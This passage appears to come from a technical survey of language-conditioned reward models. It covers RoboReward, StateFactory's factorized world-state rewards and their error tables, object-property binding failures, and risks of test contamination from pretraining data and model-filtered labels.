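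RoboReward's invented instructions are closer to the remedy that Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed, because they name things visible in the video but describe the wrong outcome. However, the instructions for ratings 3 and 4 must keep the object that the robot was supposed to move, so they teach the model to check where an object ended up more than whether it was the red one or the blue one. Lee and colleagues don't report these two kinds of error separately.

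Lee and colleagues describe three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model that Google DeepMind trained for robotics. It gave the top rating to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and to one that was holding the monkey above the towel instead of placing it there. It also gave a rating of only 2 to a robot that had opened the drawer. When the researchers asked the model to describe the videos, it named the objects correctly, but for the two failures it also described a pull or a placement that the video did not clearly show.

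These errors concern events and spatial relations, not colours. They suggest that recognizing the objects in a goal is easier than recognizing what happened to them, but three selected cases can't show how common the problem is. So the evidence for weak binding is strong for CLIP but limited for the newer reward models.

Pairs of instructions that swap the colors would test binding directly. One of ReWiND's tasks for a real robot is "put the orange cup on the red plate". Experimenters could add a red cup and an orange plate to the scene, then score videos of both outcomes under this instruction and under "put the red cup on the orange plate". A model that binds colors to objects correctly would give the matching instruction a higher score for each outcome, while one that only detects "orange", "cup", "red" and "plate" would score both instructions about the same.

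### Dividing the scene into objects again

Another approach is to restore the structure that IMAGINE received from its engineers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, do this for text. Their system, StateFactory, has a language model turn each observation into a list of objects, and each object into properties such as "location: on the table". It represents the goal in the same way. A second pretrained model measures how similar the words are, and the reward is

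r = average over goal objects k of max over scene objects i of [ sim(name_k, name_i) × match(k, i) ]

where match(k, i) is the average similarity of their properties. The maximum over scene objects resembles IMAGINE's OR, because each part of the goal has to find a single object that fits.

Shen and colleagues measure error in five text environments, including household tasks, simple science experiments and online shopping. Their error measure is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true progress. It is 0 when the correlation is perfect and about 0.71 when there is no correlation.

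| Reward model | Examples in reward training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one environment | That environment | 0.29 |
| Trained on one environment | None from the other four | 0.60 |
| Trained on all five | All five environments | 0.28 |
| Language model as judge | None | 0.32 |
| StateFactory | None | 0.30 |

The first two rows are averages over five models, calculated from the published results. They imply that the error roughly doubles in new environments, although Shen and colleagues report a larger increase of 138%. In new environments, the trained models did worse than a naive baseline whose score keeps rising (0.54). The trained models were also much smaller than the language model behind StateFactory, so the comparison doesn't show that reward training caused their poor results.

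Shen and colleagues also varied how finely StateFactory divides its observations:

| Input to the comparison with the goal | Error |
|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.57 |
| Text summary of the state | 0.43 |
| Separate objects | 0.35 |
| Separate objects with separate properties | 0.30 |

Removing irrelevant text accounts for about half of the improvement, and separating objects from properties accounts for the rest. The paper explains the separation with the phrase "blue mug on the table". If one vector represents the whole phrase, the colour interferes with detecting a change of location.

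The benefit depends on the model that extracts the objects. With one version of the language model Qwen3, the full system had an error of 0.55, no better than the naive baseline. StateFactory also did worse than the language model without object lists in two of the five environments. One was BlocksWorld (an error of 0.43 compared with 0.36), where goals specify which block lies on which. Lists of separate objects may work less well for goals about relations between objects, which IMAGINE's classifier can't judge.

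Averaging similarity across properties can also reintroduce a binding problem. Suppose the goal is a red box in a drawer, and a red box and a blue box are on a table. If the similarity is 0.6 between "red" and "blue", 0.3 between "drawer" and "table", and 1 between identical words, the red box scores (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Putting the blue box in the drawer gives it a score of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.80, so the reward rises for moving the wrong box. Putting the red box in the drawer would still score 1, but the agent might move the blue box instead if it is easier to reach. IMAGINE's network avoids this because it can learn to require every property at once.

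For images, the best recent evidence is the study by Kapl and colleagues, in which learned objects preserved part of the advantage of IMAGINE's design, mainly when the rest of the network was small. But it tested question answering about still scenes, and none of the image-based reward models above scores objects separately, so it is unclear how much such a design would help in judging goals.

### When a goal counts as undescribed

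In Playground, the experimenters can search every sentence the partner has said and confirm that "grow any plant" is not among them. With a pretrained model, they would also have to search its pretraining data. How much this matters depends on where the model learned to connect words with images.

| Reward model | Where it learned to connect words with observations | Can outsiders check for the held-out goal? |
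|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Reward training | Yes, in the instructions for the robot's recordings |
| ReWiND | Reward training | Largely, in the task sentences of the robot data |
| Du and colleagues | Flamingo's pretraining, then reward training | No |
| RoboReward | Qwen3-VL's pretraining, then reward training | Only for the reward training |
| Reward-Zero | CLIP's pretraining | No |
| StateFactory | Pretraining on text | No |

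ReWiND uses one encoder trained only on images and another trained only on text, so its reward training has to connect them. Some of its test tasks may still be familiar, because the Open X-Embodiment training data may well include robots closing doors. In that case, "close the door" was new only relative to the Meta-World training data. The version trained without Open X-Embodiment is a better test of generalization to new tasks, and its scores are lower (0.64 and 0.76).

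The reason to use a pretrained model is that it has already learned what many words mean, so a test can fairly use words from pretraining. But the test is misleading if the model has already learned from the test's own examples. Shen and colleagues' five environments and most of Lee and colleagues' robot videos were public before the models tested on them were released. A commercial model may have trained on some of these tasks and their solutions, and outsiders can't rule this out.

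Models can also influence the test labels. GPT-5 mini helped plan RoboReward's negative examples and removed those whose ratings it judged wrong. The people who checked the test set then saw its explanations. This could favour GPT-5 mini and the RoboReward models, which were trained on labels it had approved. On the test episodes whose ratings originally came from people, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of Qwen3-VL without reward training. On the rest, its error was 0.683, clearly better than Qwen3-VL's 0.894. The two groups of episodes also differ in robots and tasks, so biased labels are only one possible explanation.

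Invented words and objects would give a cleaner test. Experimenters could render Playground as images, add an object with an unfamiliar shape and call it a "dax". The partner would describe the agent grasping daxes and flowers but never mention their colours. "Grasp red flower" and "grasp red dax" would then both be new combinations, but pretraining could help with "flower" and not with "dax". If the partner described both objects equally often and the classifier judged only the flower goal correctly, its success would depend on what it already knew about flowers. If it judged both goals correctly, it would have combined "red" with a word it could have learned only from the partner.
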